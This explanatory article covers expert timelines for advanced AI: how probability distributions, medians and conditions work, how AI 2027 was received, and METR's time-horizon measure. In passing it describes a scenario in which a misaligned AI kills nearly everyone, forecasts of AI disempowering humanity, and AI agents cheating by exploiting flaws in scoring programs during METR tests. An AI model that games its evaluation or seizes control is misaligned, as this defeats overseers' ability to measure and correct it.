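# Expert timeline forecasts for advanced AI and how they express uncertainty

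## What a timeline forecast states

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability. People have made such estimates for decades. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Today forecasts come from prediction markets, surveys of AI researchers, panels of experts and experienced forecasters, small groups that build mathematical models, and heads of AI companies.

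A complete forecast specifies an event, the conditions under which the forecaster expects it, and a spread of probability over the years in which it might happen. For example, a forecaster might say, "If nobody deliberately slows AI development, there is a 10% chance that AI will match the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2027, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2055." Many forecasts lack one or two of these parts. Comparing the years they give then doesn't show whether two forecasters agree, because they may have different events, conditions or probabilities in mind.

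### The spread of probability

Call the date of arrival *T*. Nobody knows *T*, so the forecaster gives, for every year *t*, the probability that the event has happened by then:

*F(t)* = P(*T* ≤ *t*)

The cumulative curve, *F*, gives the probability that advanced AI will have arrived by the end of a given year. It can stay level or rise but never fall, because anything that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2031. The density is the slope of this curve. In yearly steps, the probability of arrival during 2030 is *F*(2030) − *F*(2029). On a graph, the density usually looks like a hill and the cumulative curve like a ramp, and each can be calculated from the other.

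The median is the year when *F* reaches 0.5, so arrival is as likely before it as after. The mode is the single most likely year. The 80% interval runs from the year when *F* reaches 0.1 to the year when it reaches 0.9, leaving a 10% chance on each side.

*F* may never reach 1. A forecaster who suspects that the event will not happen this century, or ever, reserves some probability for that outcome, so the curve levels off below 1. Readers can easily miss this when the year and the doubt appear as separate numbers. For example, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly polls AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in past forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the spring 2026 round, which asked panelists how likely it is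 that most of them will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and in what year they will agree if they do. The median expert answers were 80% and 2050.

So 2050 is not the year by which these experts think AGI as likely as not. The chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The experts' conditional figures of 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065 shrink in the same way, to 20% and 60%, and the unconditional curve crosses one half only in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, since the median answers to two questions need not belong to the same person.)

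Timeline curves are nearly always right-skewed, meaning they rise steeply and trail off slowly. The event cannot arrive in the past, but it has no latest possible date, since money, chips or ideas could run short for a few years or for fifty. Because so much of the probability lies in the tail, less than half has usually accumulated by the curve's peak, and the median falls later than the mode, which is the date at the peak.

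*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives three August forecasts for the full automation of coding that have this shape in an extreme form. The forecasters' 10% points were within five months of one another, between January and June 2027, but their 90% points were decades apart, at April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070. Eli Lifland's 10% point was about two and a half years before his median, and his 90% point was more than forty years after it.

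### One distribution, read slowly

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, is one of the best-known forecasters with short timelines. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses Kokotajlo's probability distribution from early 2026 as an example. It forecasts when an AI will be "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The mode is 2028, the median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050.

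Kokotajlo thought advanced AI was more likely to arrive in 2028 than in any other single year, but put the chance of its arrival by then at only 27%. Someone who held this view and had to bet at even odds should have bet that it would not arrive by the end of 2028.

Ord also cut the distribution up by American presidential term. The last two columns below follow from those figures by arithmetic.

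| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 to January 2029 | 28% | 28% | about 9% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 63% | about 9% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 76% | about 3% |
| Later | 24% | | |

The most likely year falls in the current term, but the most likely term is the next one. This is because the next term has four full years, while the current one had only three left, the first of them with a low chance. The most likely time therefore depends on the length of the periods being compared, which is a good reason to prefer the median when giving only one number. The median here is 2030, but nothing special happens to the curve in that year, and the median alone doesn't show the 24% probability after January 2037.

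That tail is thick even for a skewed curve. A lognormal distribution (the standard right-skewed shape, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve) with the same median and mode would reach 90% around 2040, more than ten years before Kokotajlo's does. In December 2025 Kokotajlo deliberately widened the forecast, keeping the median of the AI Futures Project's model and adding probability at both ends by judgement. At the time, Kokotajlo gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050. The curve that Ord read leaves more than 10% beyond 2050, which does not quite match the 6% figure, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact size of the far tail.

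Confusing the mode with the median has already led to misreporting. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers in 2027. They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. When the group published a new model, several newspapers compared the old mode with a new median and reported the whole difference as a delay. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo's median for AGI had actually moved from 2028 to December 2030.

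The example forecast is also out of date. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved earlier by about a year and a half, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and in November Kokotajlo and five co-authors again moved their forecasts sharply earlier.

### The event

Six milestones recur in the most cited forecasts. The AI Futures Project defined Automated Coder (AC), Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Kokotajlo's distribution above is for TED-AI. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The sixth is LEAP's definition of AGI. The table lists the milestones roughly from least to most demanding.

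| Milestone | What has to be true | Work it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| AC | A leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Software only |
| SAR | The company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI | Software only: coding, plus choosing and interpreting AI experiments |
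| AGI (LEAP) | A commercially available system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor | All cognitive work |
| TED-AI | AI matches or beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | All cognitive work |
| FAOL | For every occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | Cognitive and physical work |
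| HLMI | Unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Cognitive and physical work |

The milestones need not arrive in this order. SAR requires very high ability in a narrow field, while LEAP's AGI requires somewhat lower ability across a broad range of work, so either could come first. An AI that outperforms every machine-learning researcher might still be poor at tax law. LEAP's definition also requires the system to be on sale and within a price limit, and a company could meet the TED-AI standard in its own laboratory without meeting either requirement.

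FAOL and HLMI are harder to compare. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues also infer that when HLMI arrives, FAOL should already exist or be close, but their respondents dated FAOL decades later than HLMI. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is the advantage, such as serving on a jury. Taken literally, both include plumbing and surgery, whereas TED-AI could exist even if no robot could wire a house.

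Phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks" leave room for argument, so the AI Futures Project attached a test to each of its milestones. Each test is a thought experiment that places the future AI in the present day. An AC, using 5% of a leading company's computing power, would get coding done as fast as the company's human coders would without any AI. A SAR must pass that test too and, using a further 1% of the computing power, match the "research taste" (skill at choosing and learning from experiments) that the company's researchers would have if they were all as good as the best one. A TED-AI, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. The comparison needs to be with the present because, by the time such systems exist, human engineers will be working with AI of their own and the jobs will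 have changed. The TED-AI test is arguably easier to meet than the phrase it stands in for, because an AI could take over most remote jobs without matching the best person in each.

A further distinction applies to all six. An AI may be able to do a job years before anyone employs it, and the economy may take years more to change noticeably. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, separates these stages as capability, deployment and societal transformation. The survey's definitions of HLMI and FAOL both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so they concern capability. Even specialists can confuse the stages, as when the RAND study describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which contradicts that instruction.

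### The conditions

Most timeline forecasts are conditional. The survey's respondents estimated when HLMI would arrive assuming that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so their answers don't account for events such as world wars. The FAOL question did not include this instruction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown" for their November forecasts. LEAP's year for AGI is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

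A conditional forecast is not a prediction of what will happen. To get from one to the other, the forecaster must also say how likely the condition is and what follows if it fails. Writing *C* for the condition:

P(*T* ≤ *t*) = P(*C*) × P(*T* ≤ *t*, given *C*) + P(not *C*) × P(*T* ≤ *t*, given not *C*)

A hypothetical forecaster gives advanced AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody slows development and a 20% chance if governments do, and thinks there is a 30% chance that governments will slow it. The overall chance of arrival by 2030 is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 48%. The forecaster can therefore truthfully say both "probably by 2030, if nothing slows it" and "probably not by 2030".

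Forecasters have at least two reasons to give a conditional probability instead of an overall one. First, an overall figure also requires an estimate of how likely the condition is, which takes different knowledge. Someone who studies how fast AI improves may have no special insight into whether Congress will act. Second, conditional forecasts are more useful to the people who control the condition. Sarma and colleagues argue that officials have underused forecasts partly because a bare probability does not show how their own decisions would change the outcome, and they recommend asking how timelines would shift under different policies. In the post containing the November forecast, the forecasters also call for a pause in frontier development, which would make their own condition false. If that happened and 2027 passed without the predicted event, the forecast would be void rather than wrong.

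Forecasters do not always know which kind of forecast they have made. The appendix to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that the group's earlier documents implied its dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but that the authors had not thought much about it and some had assumed the opposite. From August 2026 on, all the group's dates assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve predates that decision, so one of its three parts, the assumption about slowdowns, was never quite settled.

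### Whether AGI is too vague to forecast

None of the six definitions in the table is generally accepted as the meaning of "AGI", and some forecasters have largely stopped using the term. The AI Futures Project says that it "basically abandon[s] the term" in favor of its own milestones and uses it only to refer loosely to them as a group.

Ord defends the idea of AGI by comparing it to a cloud around a mountain. The haze thickens gradually as hikers climb, so there is no particular step at which they enter the cloud, yet at some point they are plainly inside it and later plainly above it. The idea of being "in the cloud" is still useful to them because it tells them to bring ropes. In this comparison, AGI is the cloud and superintelligence is the clear air above. Ord concedes that the idea of AGI is most useful well in advance and least useful during the gradual transition, which Ord thinks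 has begun. In February 2026 an article in *Nature* argued that the AI of the day already counted as AGI. Ord would set the bar higher but grants that the matter is debatable.

A single timeline forecast may cover several different events. Ord's essay forecasts "transformative AI" and gives three examples of the threshold: AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or it has doubled the pace of technological progress. These events could happen years apart and in an uncertain order, so a careful forecaster would give a separate probability distribution for each. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events whose timing people discuss under the heading of timelines, including the development of a system with particular capabilities, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and the death of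 everyone.

One curve will serve for nearly all the thresholds if AI that can do AI research soon leads to AI that can do everything else, as Mowshowitz expects, but not if progress stalls between thresholds. The forecasters closest to this question are unsure which will happen. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that the step from AC to superintelligence would take less than a year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three.

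Vague definitions also matter more as forecasts get narrower. Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI runs from three years to a hundred, so a difference of two or three years between rival definitions hardly matters. Kokotajlo's August 2026 interval for AC was little more than three years wide. At that scale, a loose definition can shift the date as much as all the forecaster's other uncertainties combined. Ord is right about planning from a distance, but the critics have the better case for any forecast that names a near year or that someone intends to score.

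The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, published its latest edition on October 8, 2026, with nine forecasts for the following year. Eight of them, listed in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), describe an event in some detail. For example, one predicts that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule for purchases made by AI agents, and another that an agent that has worked for customers for a month will fail only half as often on new tasks as it did at the start. The ninth reads, in full, "AGI 2027," with no definition, condition or probability. Even more careful forecasts often omit probabilities. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* raises the question of how likely Anthropic, the AI company, thought its own prediction was.

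The State of AI Report grades its own forecasts, and by 2026 it had marked 69 of them: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Loose wording has already made grading harder. A forecast that AI agents would make "a meaningful scientific discovery" earned only a partial mark because people did not broadly agree that the reported discoveries were significant. "AGI 2027" would be even harder to grade because the result depends on how AGI is defined. AGI already existed before the forecast was made if the *Nature* article's standard is used, while the HLMI standard would require machines that can do every job on a building site.

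## Why people ask for a date and what a single date leaves out

Forecasters publish bare years such as "AGI 2027" partly because people ask for them. In the New York Times interview *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) first asked Kokotajlo how fast the AI revolution is really happening and when Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, will be fully operational. The interview's headline was "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". The celebrity news site TMZ promised a date for the end of humanity in *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human Race* (2026).

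Other people ask because they have a decision to make. An official drafting a rule for AI companies wants to know whether it will take effect before advanced AI arrives. A student wonders whether a five-year degree will still be useful by graduation. An investor wants to know whether a company will still have a business when a ten-year loan falls due. Voters have to judge how urgent a candidate's plan for displaced workers is.

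Each of these decisions has its own deadline, set by a legislative calendar, a course of study or a loan rather than by progress in AI. The decision-maker needs the probability that advanced AI will have arrived by that deadline, which is the height of the cumulative curve at that date. A median gives the curve's height at only one date, which is rarely the deadline.

### Decisions with a deadline

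A standard rule from the economics of weather forecasting shows how much this matters. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and avoids a loss of *L* if the event happens before the deadline, and is worth nothing otherwise. If *p* is the probability of the event by the deadline, the precaution saves *p* × *L* on average. It is worth buying when that exceeds the cost, which means when

*p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose a government can spend $40 million on a plan for sudden mass unemployment. The plan would avoid $1 billion in losses if advanced AI arrived by the end of 2028, and would be out of date after that. It is worth buying if the chance of arrival by then is above 4%, because 4% of $1 billion is $40 million. The government consults two forecasters, who both have a median of 2035. One gives a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2028, which would justify buying the plan, while the other gives 1%, which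 would not. If both had answered only "2035", the government would have thought that they agreed.

An official who trusts the two equally can average their probabilities, get 5.5%, and buy the plan on that basis. Averaging their medians gives 2035 again, which doesn't help the official decide.

Forecasters who seem far apart can also recommend the same action. In the three August 2026 forecasts for the full automation of coding, the dates by which arrival was 90% likely were decades apart, but all three forecasters gave at least a 10% chance of arrival by the end of June 2027. If a precaution has to be in place by then and is worth taking even at a probability below 10%, all three forecasts support it, despite their disagreement about later decades.

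Many precautions also take time to set up, and then two points on the curve matter, the date the precaution starts and the date it ends. For example, a law might take effect in January 2029 and expire in January 2033. Under Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution, which Ord divided by presidential term, there is a 28% chance that the AI arrives before the law takes effect, a 35% chance that it arrives while the law is in force, and a 37% chance that it arrives after the law expires. A planner who knew only that the median was 2030 would probably have thought the law was well timed.

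The same arithmetic applies to careers. Ord's Forethought essay uses the example of a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. Ord gave transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so if a book that comes out too late is worthless, the project keeps 80% of its expected value. Ord once thought there was no time for another book but now considers that argument weaker than it seemed. But the result depends heavily on the forecast. Under Kokotajlo's, which passes 50% in 2030, a book begun in early 2026 would keep only about half its value.

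### Hedging

Ord describes two ways policymakers misuse a wide distribution. Some treat it as permission to believe whichever date they like, as long as some expert finds it credible. Ord compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Others wait for the uncertainty to clear up, but Ord thinks it will probably last until the event is close, when only crude emergency measures will be possible.

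Ord instead recommends hedging by putting more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least ready for it. Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society put far too little effort into this. People who already work on AI risk may put in too much, in effect betting on an early date, but Ord is unsure because nobody has a full picture of their work.

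Planning only for the most likely presidential term ignores the chance that AI arrives earlier or later. By 2035, there could be other leading companies, double-digit unemployment and a Chinese chip industry built up in response to American export controls. Ord writes that the White House knew the controls might have that effect when it drafted them, but was focused on shorter timelines. A single date therefore leaves out the risk that a policy which helps if AI arrives in 2028 will do harm if it arrives in 2035.

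If advanced AI arrives late, there is also time for slow projects such as founding a research field or training students. In 2009 Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and 17 years later it had more than 10,000 members. When someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, Ord guesses that it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. But Ord also notes that fewer people work on AI safety now than probably will later, so work done today may count for more. A foundation can hedge more easily than one person with one career, because it can spread its grants over many dates. For that reason, Ord's advice is mostly about the whole portfolio of work, to which each person contributes a part.

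### *AI 2027* and its reception

*AI 2027* is a clear example of the effects of naming a year in a forecast. Lifland wrote a first version in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean joined the project, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that they ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. They published the result on April 3, 2025.

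The story follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over its coding in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the race between the United States and China continues and a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down briefly, makes its AI safe and survives. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the authors included the second ending partly so that readers would not think them more confident of disaster than they were.

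By the time *AI 2027* was published, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, but the authors kept the story's 2027 date. In *Introducing AI 2027*, posted on Astral Codex Ten on launch day and subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", Alexander explained that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and that changing the story "would be annoying". He suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a one-in-five chance of events moving that quickly. In a footnote to the scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues also explained that it depicted "something like our mode" and that their medians were later.

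A story with this much detail cannot be probable as a whole, and Lifland told AXRP that the authors had to trade detail against likelihood. Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't solve the problem. Lifland gave the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always chose the likeliest outcome would never include one, but if the months are independent, the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or 52%. The most probable story would therefore be calmer than the future probably will be.

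Few readers saw these qualifications, and the authors did not always repeat them. In an interview for a New York Times column published in launch week, Kokotajlo predicted AI agents "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so" (quoted from The Star's syndicated copy, *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead*, 2025). The columnist wrote that the authors expected AI to surpass human intelligence within two or three years, which was roughly true of Kokotajlo but not of Lifland. Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had said something very close to a firm prediction, though the press is often blamed for turning the scenario into one.

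Lifland told AXRP that the scenario drew far more attention than its authors had expected, at about the 90th percentile of what had seemed possible beforehand. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and the careers charity 80,000 Hours made a video summary. Lifland thinks the title was one reason so many people focused on the date. Lifland believes many of them correctly learned that advanced AI might come soon, but that some fixed on exactly 2027 and others were annoyed to find that it was not the authors' median forecast.

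At the end of December 2025 the group published a new forecasting model, and in January several newspapers reported a delay. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The headline in Inc, a business magazine, was "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", although humanity does not die out before 2030 in the scenario's grim ending.

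The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns* was more careful. It correctly described 2027 as the authors' most likely year, but then compared it with a new date of 2034 for superintelligence. It also put the delay at about three years, which does not fit a move from 2027 to 2034. The article did quote Kokotajlo's post saying "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published", so a reader who noticed it could have worked out that the comparison was wrong.

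The AI Futures Project replied on January 27 with a list of the errors. Some articles had implied that the authors were once confident of 2027. Several, including the Independent's, had compared the old mode with the result of running the new model once with every input set to its median value. That result is neither a mode nor a true median, and it can be quite different from the median of many runs with varied inputs. The inputs were also Lifland's, but the articles attributed the result to Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved later by about two and a half years, and Lifland's by about three and a half.

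The group accepted part of the blame because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode, and it changed the website to show Kokotajlo's forecast first. It had added a clarifying note to the front page of *AI 2027* only in November 2025, seven months after publication. In July 2026 it released its next large project, *AI 2040*. Axios reported that the group wants governments and companies to delay superintelligence until 2040, so the year in the title is a proposal, not a forecast.

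### How people respond to uncertainty

Forecasters may leave out the uncertainty because they fear that readers will trust a range less than a single number. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), which reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read a statistic on a subject such as unemployment or migration. Some saw only the number, some also saw a numerical range, and others were told in words that the true figure might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

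Those statistics described the present, and people might respond differently to uncertainty in a forecast. John Kerr and colleagues examined this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), which includes an international experiment with 10,519 people. A numerical range around COVID-19 figures slightly lowered trust in the figures and did not affect trust in the source. A further experiment found similarly small effects for estimates of current and future figures. Vague verbal statements again lowered trust more than numerical ranges did, though the size of the effect varied between countries.

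This is only partly reassuring for forecasters, because the ranges in such experiments are much narrower than an 80% interval that starts next year and ends after 2050. A reader who accepts that unemployment is between 3.9% and 4.3% may still conclude that someone with the wider interval knows nothing. Ord imagines a clever policymaker who finally understands Kokotajlo's curve and replies that Kokotajlo has "no idea when it will happen". Ord calls this a pretty good summary, and a much better one than "4 years", which nearly everyone would take to mean between three and five.

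Better decisions matter more than trust, and the evidence from weather forecasting is encouraging. In *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error* (2012), Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc asked participants to manage a road maintenance company. Each night they could pay to salt the roads or risk a larger penalty if ice formed, the same choice between cost and loss that the government faced above. Some participants saw only a predicted low temperature, while others also saw the probability of freezing. Those who saw the probability salted more often when they should have and less often when they shouldn't, and they trusted the forecast more. When the forecasts became less accurate, participants who saw only a temperature grew reluctant to act on them, and adding the probability reduced that effect.

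The participants saw many nights and could learn how to act on a 20% chance of ice, whereas advanced AI will arrive for the first time only once. The experiment therefore supports giving people probabilities, but it cannot show that they will use them as well without practice.

Words such as "likely" are a poor substitute for numbers. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled an official estimate from 1951 that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65%, but the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase had odds in mind that ranged from 20% to 80%.

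*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), by David Budescu and colleagues, reports a similar problem in 24 countries. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%, but members of the public tended to interpret its phrases as probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase brought their interpretations closer to the official meaning.

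AI companies have the same difficulty. Redwood Research took some of Anthropic's wording about its early-2027 prediction, such as "we expect", to imply a probability above 50%.

### One number or several

There is still a reasonable case for giving a single year, because people remember it and know when to check it. A forecaster who says only that AI might come soon or might take decades can never be proved wrong. Kokotajlo and colleagues defended *AI 2027* on similar grounds, writing that concrete predictions "make it possible to evaluate years later who was right". Redwood Research took Anthropic's early date seriously for the same reason, and expected events to clearly disprove it by mid-2027.

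Ord replies that people check a named year in the wrong way. Academics may mean a median, but most listeners take the year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". If 2027 passes without superhuman AI, Ord expects many people to dismiss *AI 2027*, and perhaps everyone who worries about AI risk, as discredited. Yet that outcome would be consistent with what its authors believed in April 2025, when they thought a later arrival more likely than not. Even a well-calibrated forecaster, one whose probabilities match how often things happen, should see about half of events arrive after the median date they gave.

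Ord has the stronger argument, because a probability with a deadline can also be checked on a known day. One outcome can't refute either a 28% forecast or a median. A bare year seems easier to test only because it leaves out the probability, and listeners then assume a certainty that the forecaster never had.

Single years also make people seem to disagree when they don't. According to Ord, people who worry about AI risk often point out that the world could be transformed within a few years, and more cautious people answer that ten to twenty years is more likely. Both statements are true under Ord's own probability distribution.

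The table compares four ways of describing Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve to someone with a decision to make by January 2029.

| Wording | Chance of arrival by January 2029 | Chance of a long wait |
|---|---|---|
| "2030" | Not given | Not given |
| "80% likely to be between 2027 and some time after 2050" | More than 10% | At least 10% beyond 2050 |
| "28% by January 2029" | 28% | Not given, though 72% is left for later dates or never |
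| "28% by January 2029 and 76% by January 2037" | 28% | 24% after January 2037 |

The range shows how uncertain the forecaster is but doesn't help much with a deadline inside it. Readers may also mistake its ends for firm limits, even though there is a 20% chance that the event falls outside them. Two points on the curve are the best of the four for general use. They take only a few more words than one point and let readers estimate the probability for dates in between. An official with one fixed deadline needs only the probability for that date.

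Press coverage can also preserve both a probability and its deadline. In 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, supported Coxon's warning and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", as quoted by AfroTech. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* included both the number and the deadline, though other coverage of the warning was billed as revealing "when".

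Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, gave a fuller forecast in an open letter to family members on November 26, 2026. He put the chance that AI destroys or disempowers humanity before the end of 2030 at about a coin toss, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. He also gave a 5–20% chance that people will be unable to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027. Faisal (2026), in *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*, kept the probability, the deadline and the condition in the full headline but mentioned only survival, whereas Jurkovic's coin toss also covered losing control of the future.

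## The measures that track AI progress

METR, the Berkeley nonprofit where Jurkovic works, publishes a chart of AI progress that is among the most widely quoted evidence about timelines. It shows the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Forecasters also use scores on individual tests and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Individual scores are the easiest to understand, but they soon stop being useful.

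### Test scores and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, and an AI's score is usually the percentage it gets right. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The best score on it was about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. The next model can gain at most six points on FrontierMath, however much better it is at mathematics.

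The percentage scale itself makes such a rise look sudden. Statisticians usually model test scores with a logistic curve, an S-shape in which each equal step in ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same amount. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) A score of 40% means odds of 0.67 and a score of 94% means odds of 15.7, which is about 23.5 times higher. An imaginary series of models whose odds rose 23.5-fold every nine months would score

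0.1% → 3% → 40% → 94% → 99.7%

Only the 40% and the 94% are real FrontierMath scores. Ability rises by the same amount at each step, but the percentages barely change at first, then rise by 37 and 54 points, and then appear to stop.

Single benchmarks are a poor basis for long forecasts. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast the scores of much later AIs, because people have not yet written tests hard enough to challenge those AIs.

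Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always stands for the same amount of warming. Without such a unit, one can't say whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down. A higher score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but not of how much better it is. Lewis notes that on a task such as making scientific breakthroughs, going from never succeeding to succeeding occasionally would matter more than any later gain in the success rate.

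### How METR measures a time horizon

To address these problems, METR rates tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method, and METR has since revised the tasks.

The first step is to collect tasks. The set that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, and none takes more than 30 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that marks the result. It must also be one connected piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems, which is not a 1,000-hour task because 1,000 people could share it. A typical long task is fixing a complicated program in which each repair reveals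 another fault.

METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate for those.

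Next, the AI attempts each task several times without human help, using software that lets it run commands and see the results. Reviewers look for attempts where it cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, and correct the scores.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. Write *p* for the AI's chance of success on a task, *t* for the time the task takes a human, *h* for the 50% time horizon and *β* for the steepness of the curve. The equation is

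log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* × (log *h* − log *t*)

When *t* equals *h*, the right side is zero, the odds are even and *p* is 50%. A computer searches for the values of *h* and *β* that best match the AI's successes and failures. The 80% horizon follows from the same curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4, so

log(80% horizon) = log *h* − (log 4) / *β*

Suppose an AI attempts tasks of five different lengths, with 20 attempts at each length. A curve with *h* = 1 hour and *β* = 1 fits the invented results below almost perfectly.

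| Human time | Successes in 20 attempts | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 19 | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 16 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 10 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 4 | 20% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 6% |

This AI has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. A less consistent AI with the same 50% horizon but a *β* of 0.5 would have an 80% horizon of under four minutes. The two would look identical on a chart of 50% horizons, but the first would be much more useful to someone who needs reliable work.

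The time horizon measures how hard a task an AI can do, though people often take it to be how long the AI can work on its own. On tasks that it completes, the AI is typically several times faster than a person. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it has an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

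The contractors whose times METR uses as a human baseline knew nothing about a project beyond the instructions, so they probably took longer than an employee who works on it every day. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, and says an eight-hour horizon on its tasks doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs.

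### The error bars

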